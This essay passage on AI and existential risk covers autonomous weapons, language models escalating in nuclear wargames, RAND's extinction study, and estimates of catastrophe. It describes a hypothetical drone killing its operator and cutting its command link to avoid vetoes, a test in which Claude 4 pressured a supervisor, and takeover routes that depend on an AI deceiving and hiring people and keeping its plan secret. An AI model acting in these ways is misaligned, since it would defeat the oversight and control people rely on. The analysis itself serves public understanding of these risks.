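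A scenario involving a US Air Force drone shows how this rule could go wrong. At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the Air Force's work on testing AI, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed an operator's permission to attack. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders. News organisations reported this as a real simulation, but Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

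The story is therefore an argument about incentives, like the one about the coffee robot, and not evidence that a drone has done this or would do it. The argument depends on how the designers score the drone. Destroying the tower helps only if the drone can earn points without permission once the link is gone. If an attack earned points only when a person had approved it, and silence counted as a refusal, the drone would gain nothing by cutting the link. It might still have a reason to deceive the operator into approving an attack.

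### What is known about autonomous attacks

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people concerns Libya. In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and attacked convoys and troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel added that operators had programmed these weapons to attack without needing a data link.

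The panel did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, and it did not say that one had killed anyone. Some news reports nevertheless took the panel's account to mean that a machine had killed people by its own decision for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The panel's report is good evidence that the weapon was in Libya, but the public evidence does not settle whether it attacked autonomously there.

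There are similar doubts about later wars. Maas and colleagues report that Israel's armed forces used swarms of drones in Gaza in May 2021 to locate, identify and strike targets. They also report that drones capable of full autonomy have flown in Ukraine, but that it is hard to know whether anyone has used them in that mode. Wreckage may show what a drone could do, but not whether a person chose its last target. If a pilot picks a tank and the drone steers itself there after losing contact with the pilot, it is not an autonomous weapon as defined earlier, though it may look like one from the ground.

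In 2025, Perlo and colleagues wrote that armies were not yet widely using fully autonomous robots in combat. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, similarly cites activists who say that armies have in a few cases used drones that can strike targets independently, but not on a large scale. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, lists Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where weapons with some autonomy have caused concern.

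### Escalation at machine speed

The mistakes described so far end when the weapon stops, but a mistake can grow if a machine on the other side responds to it. Suppose two countries send patrol drones to a disputed border, and each programs its drones to match the force used against them. If the drones' sensors overestimate that force by 20 per cent, each reply is 1.2 times as strong as the last action. After 20 replies, the force is 38 times its original level. At half a second per reply, this takes ten seconds, barely enough time for an officer to read the first alert. If the sensors had instead underestimated the force by 20 per cent, it would have fallen to about 1 per cent of its original level after 20 replies.

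Neither government chose to escalate, and testing one side's drones alone would not reveal the problem. A simple precaution is to cap the force that drones may use without new orders, but a government that fears losing the first minute of a war may set a high cap or none.

The potential harm is greater with nuclear weapons. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to Maas and colleagues, it could launch the country's nuclear weapons semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin, although it still included a few human operators. They find that few states now seem seriously interested in automating launch decisions.

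AI can also raise the risk of nuclear war without controlling a launch. Maas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unintended escalation. Inadvertent escalation occurs when leaders act on wrong information, for example because AI-generated disinformation has misled them about a crisis. Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party provokes a war between two others, perhaps by a cyberattack on the systems that one of them uses to command its nuclear forces. Accidental escalation results from failures of people and machines, and no properly informed leader orders it.

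AI could also make deliberate escalation more attractive. If underwater drones could track a country's missile submarines, an enemy might believe it could destroy all the submarines in a surprise attack. The country might then fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to fire first. This could happen even if the drones did not work well, as long as both governments believed they did.

### Language models as advisers in a nuclear crisis

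Governments may also ask AI for advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader who keeps that promise could still rely on a language model's summary of a crisis or its list of options.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary nations in invented crises (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*). Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

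*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally escalating further than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

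At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule pushed an already extreme action to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

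GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under time pressure. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. A government that tested the model only in crises without a deadline would have judged it restrained. Payne notes, however, that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

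The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, and a side won if its lead became large enough. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. The objective was therefore misspecified in the way discussed earlier, which makes the lack of concessions less surprising. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for strong statistical confidence in all the findings.

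Jensen and colleagues obtained much more cautious answers. They asked eight models questions based on 151 scenarios, repeated each question five times, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent.

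Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Payne counted games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once, and an average game involved about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it, which is about half the 95 per cent that Payne found. The rest of the difference probably reflects the rules of the game, the different models, and the growing pressure from an opponent that keeps escalating.

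The answers in the larger study were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models in a board game where launching was always the winning move. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

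The benchmark used single multiple-choice questions and had no answers from human experts for comparison. An earlier wargame about the United States and China, which Jensen and colleagues summarise, did include national-security experts and found that models could be more aggressive than the experts. None of these studies shows how often a real leader would follow a model's advice. They do give a good reason not to rely on a single answer, since a model that recommends waiting may recommend threatening nuclear war when asked the same question again.

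### Whether such weapons could cause a global catastrophe

Maas and colleagues concluded that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely, in the near future, to kill at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They reasoned that armies would need too many drones and already have other weapons that can kill on that scale. A million deaths is a tenth of the lower threshold for a global catastrophe given earlier.

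The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated the cost of an attack with small killer drones of the sort shown in the "Slaughterbots" films. If each drone costs $100, half of them succeed and delivery doubles the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Killing a million would take 2 million drones and $400 million. If each drone instead cost $500 and only 5 per cent succeeded, killing a million would take 20 million drones and $20 billion. A large country could afford either sum, so money is not the main obstacle.

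The argument about production has weakened since 2023. Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. In October 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine alone could make four million drones a year. Most of Ukraine's drones need a pilot and many fail to reach a target, but a country at war can build millions of small drones.

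An attacker would still have to bring the drones within range of victims in several regions, probably without anyone noticing the preparations, and keep the attack going while people hid, jammed the drones or shot them down. Alexey Turchin, who has studied this risk, thinks drone swarms could become catastrophic only if drones became extremely cheap, defences fell behind and armies adopted swarms as a strategic weapon. Even then, he thinks they would be unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn expects that swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most larger nuclear weapons.

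Nuclear war is the more plausible route, because the weapons already exist in sufficient numbers. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries, according to Maas and colleagues. An autonomous weapon could cause deaths on that scale if it started such a war with a mistaken attack. The next section discusses whether even a nuclear war could cause human extinction. Autonomous weapons could also cause great harm by spreading other weapons, such as germs or poisons, though Maas and colleagues consider research on this too preliminary to support firm conclusions.

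### The case for autonomy and the case for a ban

The strongest military argument for autonomy is speed, since waiting for permission during a missile attack could get a ship's crew killed. Autonomous weapons can also work when an enemy jams their radio links, and they let a few operators control many machines while staying out of danger.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because they need not act from fear, anger or a wish to survive. The Tornado case gives this argument some support. The Patriot crew had only a minute to protect themselves from what they believed was a missile heading towards them. An unmanned battery could have waited for better information, if its designers had valued a friendly aircraft more than a radar. But the same case also counts against relying on automatic classification, because the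 crew's fear came from the computer's mistake.

Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians or judge when harm to civilians is excessive. Some also argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, even if that person is a legitimate target. Others object that when such a weapon kills the wrong people, the commander, the operator and the programmer may each be able to say truthfully that they did not choose the victims.

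The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrict the rest. This distinction roughly matches the risk of false alarms. A weapon that attacks people in a town has to distinguish a few fighters from thousands of civilians who look much like them, whereas far fewer things resemble an incoming missile. The Patriot shootings show that weapons aimed at equipment can also kill the wrong people, so the restrictions would matter too.

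The latest attempt to agree on binding rules failed in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

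About 100 countries had supported binding rules, and Khaama Press reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), some observers and former military officers therefore think states should be ready to consider a new process outside the convention. Such a process could produce a treaty sooner, but the countries that make many of the weapons would probably not sign it.

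Any treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval. A ban would be easier to check if it required armies to record who approved each attack, though they would have to be willing to show those records to outsiders.

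## What it would take for machines to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment

If an autonomous weapon started a nuclear war by mistake, billions of people might die, but there would probably be survivors in many parts of the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that, to be existential, the disaster would also have to spread, continue despite people's attempts to stop it, and leave the survivors no way to recover. The paper adds that evidence for one of these steps does not establish the others.

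### From deadly machines to an existential outcome

To kill everyone, a group of machines would need to obtain sufficiently destructive means and keep control of them. If they seized one missile base, the army that owned it would try to retake or destroy it. The machines would also have to survive the wider human response, which could include shutting down networks and bombing data centres. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts the ability to learn about a threat and respond to it among humanity's advantages.

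The machines would then have to deal with survivors on islands, in deserts and in the Arctic. They could leave some people alive, but only if those people could not support themselves or have children. If 100 communities were isolated enough to survive the first attack, and the machines had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6 per cent. For an even chance of destroying them all, the machines would need a 99.3 per cent chance of destroying each one.

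Throughout this process, the machines would need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which they cannot now get without human workers. If they killed power station staff too early, they would lose electricity before they reached the last survivors.

Permanent disempowerment requires much less killing, and perhaps none.

| Step | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting access to power over people | Requires the means to kill nearly everyone | Requires a hold on armies, economies or essential services |
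| Surviving the human response | Required | Required, unless people never resist |
| Reaching dispersed survivors | Required | Not required if isolated groups are too weak to matter |
| Running without human labour | Required, at least until the remaining people cannot recover | Not required, because people can go on doing the work |
| Making the outcome permanent | Follows automatically | Requires control that never lapses |

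The last row gives a reason to doubt that disempowerment would be permanent. Extinction cannot be reversed, but machines that ruled over living people would have to prevent or defeat every rebellion. Disempowerment would not be existential if people ever regained control.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. It examined whether AI could use nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate to kill every human. It did not examine whether an AI would try, and it did not count a collapse with survivors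 as extinction.

The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, RAND also judged that strict safeguards make it impossible "at present" for AI to start a nuclear war, but said this could change if governments brought AI into nuclear decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access. The finding about extinction does not depend on those safeguards, so it is more likely to remain true.

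RAND was less reassuring about pathogens. It could not tell whether a pathogen attack was a likely extinction risk, but would not rule it out. It still expected people, rather than an autonomous AI, to carry out such an attack. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. For only 4,000 to survive, the disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. Many communities would also isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so an AI would have to find some other way to reach them. By then the AI might no longer be working. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's judgement that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" after enough deaths.

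The third scenario was geoengineering, a deliberate large-scale change to the climate. The team judged that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, even if AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Enough of them could make the planet uninhabitable, so RAND called this a true extinction threat and said it might disprove its hypothesis. However, it was unclear what AI would contribute. Whoever tried this would have to hide a very large industrial operation, and its effects, from international monitoring.

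An attacker could also combine methods so that one made up for the shortcomings of another. RAND warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A catastrophe with survivors could therefore still end in extinction.

According to RAND, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical factories;
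- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover the plan;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, though he accepts that someone might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve pandemic monitoring, which would help against an attack by either a machine or a person.

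### Losing control first and dying out later

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had overlooked an easier route to extinction, in which an AI takes control first. It argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country, because a show of strength is usually enough to end resistance. It gave the example of the Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants and surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI might similarly take control by force, persuasion or both, and then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The group also objected that RAND gave no reason why an AI more intelligent than RAND's analysts would use only the three methods they had studied.

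In the scenario the reply describes, two of RAND's requirements would be easier to meet. An AI that was already in control could have people build the robots and power stations that would later replace them, so it would not have to do without human labour from the start. It also might not need to aim for extinction. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, it could take the land, water and energy people need to survive and use them for some other purpose, and nobody could stop it. RAND's claim that extinction must be deliberate is convincing when people can still fight back against an attack, but much less so when they have already lost control.

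However, the slow route would still require an AI to gain and keep control, which would be difficult. When Germany bombed Rotterdam, its army had already invaded the Netherlands, and the Dutch could expect most of their people to survive a surrender. The occupation ended after five years because Germany's enemies still held territory elsewhere. An AI would have to control every major country, or at least be able to hold out against those it did not control. A slow plan would also give people more time to discover it and organise. The Existential Risk Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that no calculation could prove or disprove it.

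RAND's study is therefore good evidence that it would be very difficult for machines to exterminate humanity suddenly. Its three scenarios did not cover extinction after a loss of control, so it is weak evidence about that risk.

### The objection that AI has no body

Many people doubt that AI could cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, because software has no body. They argue that a program on a server cannot shoot anyone or repair a power line, and that people can switch the server off.

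Software already controls physical equipment that people have connected to networks. In one scenario published by RAND, AI takes control of water and power supplies, robots and drones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet by infecting large numbers of computers, which he thought could cause billions of dollars of damage. According to CityNews, some experts find this far-fetched because the internet is fragmented. Even if he is right, attacks on power grids and banks could kill people without coming close to killing everyone.

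An AI can also act through people. It could earn or steal money and hire workers by email, and they might never learn that their employer was a machine. In the test described earlier, Claude 4 tried to pressure a fictional supervisor using only a message.

A plan would be much harder to keep secret if many people worked on it. Suppose an AI had 200 helpers who knew enough to expose the plan, and each had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that it stayed secret would be about 13 per cent for one year and about 0.2 per cent for three years. An AI could improve these odds by telling each helper very little, but it could not easily disguise a large chemical works or a private army.

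*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) compares the world's robots, including driverless cars and drones, to arms and legs that an AI could one day direct. If many robots had the same security weakness, an attacker or an uncontrolled AI might be able to take over large numbers of them at once. Vermeer and colleagues recommend that designers build in safety from the start and favour robots that do only one kind of job. They also warn that if robots had taken over most repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore services after an attack.

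The objection is wrong about harm in general, since software can kill through the equipment and people it reaches. It is a stronger argument against extinction, where robots matter most. Hired workers, hijacked power stations and stolen money are useful to an AI only while human society keeps functioning. An AI that was killing off its human workforce would need robots that could take over every essential job.

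### Replacing human labour

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* put the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. These robots mostly weld, lift or assemble in one place, and they could not run a mine or repair a damaged substation.

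Nobody knows how many robots it would take to replace human labour, but 1 billion, or about one for every eight people, is a useful figure for comparison. Growing from 5 million to 1 billion would require a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings, so the time required depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Time for the stock to double | Time from 5 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|
| 8 years (growth of 9% a year, as in 2025) | 61 years |
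| 2 years | 15 years |
| 1 year | 7.6 years |
| 6 months | 3.8 years |

At present, the time it takes for the number of robots to double depends mainly on companies' demand for them. If robots built other robots, it would depend on how much work each new one required. Suppose each robot spent 4,000 hours a year building more robots, a new robot took 10,000 hours of work, including its share of the mines, factories and power stations, and a tenth of all robots wore out each year. The stock would gain 40 per cent a year (4,000/10,000) and lose 10 per cent, so it would grow by 30 per cent a year and double in about 2.6 years. If a new robot took 20,000 hours, the stock would grow by 10 per cent a year and double in 7.3 years. At 40,000 hours, the robots could only replace those that wore out.

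Other limits would remain however many robots were available. New mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, and engineers have to test new designs in the physical world, where equipment limits the speed of experiments. The most advanced chips are especially difficult to make because they depend on a few very complex factories and on suppliers in many countries. If robots could make 99 per cent of their own parts but needed people for the rest, production would still stop without people.

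The robots would also have to be far more versatile than most in use today. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, companies and other professional users bought about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots in 2025. Many such robots still need a person to control them remotely. The federation thinks that high training and maintenance costs, unresolved safety standards and the lack of a strong business case are holding the market back. Consumers bought about 34 million robots that year, but these were mostly household machines with narrow tasks.

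TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) adds that many humanoids do not yet do productive work. Research institutes and companies bought some of them to collect data for training AI models. The article also cites a Bank of America forecast that manufacturers will ship about 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and that annual shipments could reach 1.2 million by 2030. That growth would double shipments roughly every 13 months. If it continued and no robot wore out, the total number of humanoids would pass 1 billion in about 2040. This extrapolation is very optimistic, because the forecast already requires sales to rise about thirteenfold in a single year.

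AI could shorten the doubling time by making robots easier to program and design. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured on a small scale how much it helped with programming. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Only one team could use Claude. Each team had to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then by steering the dog with their own software, and finally by getting it to find and fetch the ball by itself.

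The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the dog and reading its sensors. The other team read false claims online, gave up on the easiest way to connect, and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But once connected to the camera, that team wrote its control program faster. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself. The Claude team once told its dog to walk forward for five seconds at a metre per second, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the dog and switch it off.

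This was a single experiment over one day. All the participants normally used Claude at work, so losing it may have slowed the second team and exaggerated the difference. AI models have also improved since November 2025, so a repeat might show a larger benefit. But the experiment only measured how well people could program an existing robot with AI's help. Anthropic says that designing and building new hardware is a different problem, and that it does not know how much slow physical testing will limit AI's progress. The result gives some reason to expect that AI will soon be able to operate unfamiliar robots, but little evidence that it could run a mine, a chip factory and a power grid without people.

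### Sudden and gradual routes

Critics often complain that warnings about extinction leave out the steps that would lead to it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, has himself written that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", CityNews reports. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) criticizes the research literature for a similar omission. It proposes tracing each risk from a hazard, such as a dangerous ability, through an event to its consequences, and treating sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

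Chin included sudden loss of control partly because leading AI companies already test their models for abilities that could lead to it. These tests are less useful for gradual loss of control, because people could come to depend on a large number of models that each passed. Chin also distinguishes linear pathways, where one failure leads to the next, from non-linear ones, where small failures interact and grow through feedback. A sudden escape by one AI is closer to a linear pathway, while growing dependence is closer to a non-linear one. Inspections that looked only for a single faulty machine could therefore easily miss growing dependence.

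Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe two sequences that roughly match this distinction. One is the spreading disaster outlined at the start of this section. The other, a gradual loss of influence as in the ambulance example, need not involve a disaster.

A sudden takeover would be easier to recognise than a gradual one, but people might have only hours or days to respond. The machines would also have to replace human labour almost at once, unless enough people agreed to work for them. Given the present state of robotics, this is a serious weakness in any scenario where an AI quickly kills most of humanity.

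A gradual loss of control avoids that problem, because people keep the machines running throughout, but it may be hard to make permanent. As long as the machines depend on human workers, those workers can refuse to maintain them, and a government can train people to do without the machines. This bargaining power would shrink as robots took over more of the work. Disempowerment can therefore begin before machines are self-sufficient, but it would be much easier to make permanent once they are. Gradual disempowerment could also make extinction possible later, because people might build the robot workforce themselves, for ordinary commercial reasons, before anyone thought of it as a danger.

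Secure computers and reliable off switches help against a sudden takeover, but guarding against gradual disempowerment requires people to keep the skills and legal authority to replace the machines they use.

### Whether disempowerment is existential if people live well

Machines that took control might give everyone good health, plenty of free time and a comfortable home, but leave humans permanently unable to change the direction of civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as an existential outcome, since their definition of permanent disempowerment allows for survival and material prosperity. It is less clear whether the scenario meets Bostrom's definition, which requires the drastic destruction of humanity's potential for *desirable* development.

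One argument against calling permanent disempowerment existential is that people value control mainly for what it brings them. If billions of people lived excellent lives for millions of years, humanity would seem to have fulfilled much of its potential. Most individuals already have almost no influence over the long-term future, and nobody controls civilisation as a whole, so a person who was happy under the machines might reasonably doubt that she had lost much.

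The main reply is that people today can still correct their mistakes together, even though no individual is in charge. If well-meaning machines had taken permanent control in 1700 and preserved the values then common among the powerful, they might have preserved slavery, and people who later realised it was wrong could not have ended it. Present-day values probably contain errors as well, so a comfortable world that nobody could change might fall far short of what people would otherwise have achieved.

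The prosperity might also not last. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the machines would stop treating people well, this would more likely than not happen within about 700 years. People could then do nothing about it, whereas they can sometimes replace a human government that treats them badly.

These replies treat control as a means to good lives and moral progress. Some people also think that governing themselves is valuable in its own right. If so, losing that ability permanently could be existential no matter how well the machines behaved. Others would accept the loss if the machines were reliably kind and could improve their own values as people's understanding grew.

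On Bostrom's definition, prosperous disempowerment is best treated as existential if it closes off most of the better futures that people could have reached. This seems likely if the machines' goals are fixed and nobody can correct them. It is still much less bad than extinction for the people alive at the time, and a single figure for "existential risk" that combines the two outcomes hides this difference.

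## How likely an existential outcome is judged to be

Many published estimates give a single figure for extinction and permanent disempowerment together, and some give no date. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent may be referring to the chance that machines will kill everyone within ten years, or the chance that they will one day govern people who live comfortably but cannot remove them from power. People reach such figures by splitting the claim into steps and estimating the probability of each, by polling researchers and forecasters, or by relying on their own judgement.

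### Carlsmith's six steps

In the best-known attempt to work through the steps, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that machines would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070. He considered machines that would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened.

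| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such machines | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Machines that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than machines that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some machines in use seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
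| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure about the third step. He expected it to be very hard to build a machine that would never seek power in any situation. But a machine only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many faults before anyone used it. At the fourth step, his main reason for hope was that smaller accidents would warn people first. The fifth step is a large jump from the fourth, because $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

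In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate steps. Small changes to the steps can raise the total by about this much. For example, treating the first two steps as certain and leaving the others unchanged gives 9.9 per cent. Carlsmith also tried low and high figures for every step, and the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. Even his central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

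One criticism is that long chains of steps push estimates down. Six steps with a 90 per cent chance each have a combined chance of only 53 per cent. If the right figure for each step were 95 per cent and a cautious forecaster wrote 85, the combined figure would fall from 74 to 38 per cent. Forecasters may also judge later steps without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Anyone judging the fifth step has to picture a world where machines have already done $1 trillion of damage despite earlier warnings, and people in such a world are probably not good at controlling machines. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

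Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible. He repeated the exercise with three steps, which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The agreement is weak evidence, since he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent. He also treats the total as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the steps did not. For example, someone might build dangerous machines out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

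The opposite criticism is that the steps leave out reasons for safety. Each step is something that has to go wrong, so nothing prompts a forecaster to think about what might go right. A sceptic could add a seventh step, that no government bans the machines in time, and give it 70 per cent, which would lower the total to 3.6 per cent. But this would count the chance of a ban twice if the forecaster had already allowed for it, and Carlsmith had allowed for regulation, product recalls and international agreements.

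The criticism is harder to answer when the doubt is about the whole scenario. Carlsmith himself suspects that detailed visions of the future like this are generally wrong, and he admits that most people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it. He could adjust for these doubts only roughly.

The method is more useful for finding where people disagree than for resolving the disagreement. Thorstad's objections to the instrumental argument, for example, are reasons to lower the third and fourth figures. RAND's study of extinction hardly affects the fifth, because humanity could be disempowered without everyone being killed.

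### Polling AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. Others were given a narrower version of the question, either about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI or about the next 100 years only.

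AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed those from people invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

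The median is the middle answer, so a few very high answers barely affect it, but they raise the mean. If five researchers answered 1, 2, 10, 20 and 60 per cent, the median would be 10 and the mean 18.6. The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent once slightly more than half of them choose 10 or above.

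The low response rate would inflate the results if worried researchers were more likely to reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that if they were three times as likely to reply to the 2023 survey, the share who put the chance at 10 per cent or more might really be about 20 per cent instead of 40. The same assumption would cut the 51 per cent in the latest survey to about 26 per cent. The survey could also be biased in the other direction, because AI Impacts thinks it underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less.

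A self-selected audience can give very different answers. At a public event at Harvard, the mean answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5 per cent before the discussion began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording differed slightly and the event took place more than two years after the survey, but much of the gap probably came from who attended.

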